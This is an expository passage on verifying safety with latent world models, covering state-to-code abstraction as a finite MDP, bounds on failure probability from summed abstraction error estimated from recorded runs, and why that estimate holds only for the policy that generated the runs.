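A latent world model can avoid this problem. It uses an encoder to turn each state into a code, and predicts the next code instead of the next state. If the number of codes is finite, the latent model is a finite MDP that a checker can solve exactly. Its blocks are the sets of states with the same code, so the positions 1.000 and 1.001 would usually be in the same block. A bad state must not have the same code as a harmless one.

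The abstraction error in a state is the total variation distance between the latent model's prediction and the true distribution of the next code. For a policy that depends only on the code, the argument about separation also works with averages. The failure probabilities within T steps differ by at most

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\bigl[\eta(s_t, a_t)\bigr],$$

where $\eta(s_t, a_t)$ is the error in the state and action at step t, averaged over runs of the concrete model. The latent model therefore doesn't have to be accurate in states that the policy rarely visits.

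Recorded runs provide a simple upper bound on this average. The bound is 1 minus the probability that the latent model gave to the code that came next, averaged over the recorded transitions. If it is 0.002, the total error over 50 steps is at most 0.1, plus a margin for sampling error. The bound is tight only for nearly deterministic models. If two codes are equally likely to come next and the latent model correctly gives each a probability of 0.5, the bound is 0.5 although the true error is 0. When the concrete model is a neural sampler, the checker can instead call it many times from the same state and compare the frequencies of the codes with the predicted probabilities, but a physical system can rarely return to exactly the same state.

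The measured average error applies only to the policy that produced the runs. In Delgrange's 2026 proposal for verifiable world models, a delivery robot can stay in the main corridor and never try the shortcut. The model's errors about the shortcut then don't affect the average, however large they are. If a scheduler sends the robot through the shortcut, the earlier measurement no longer applies.
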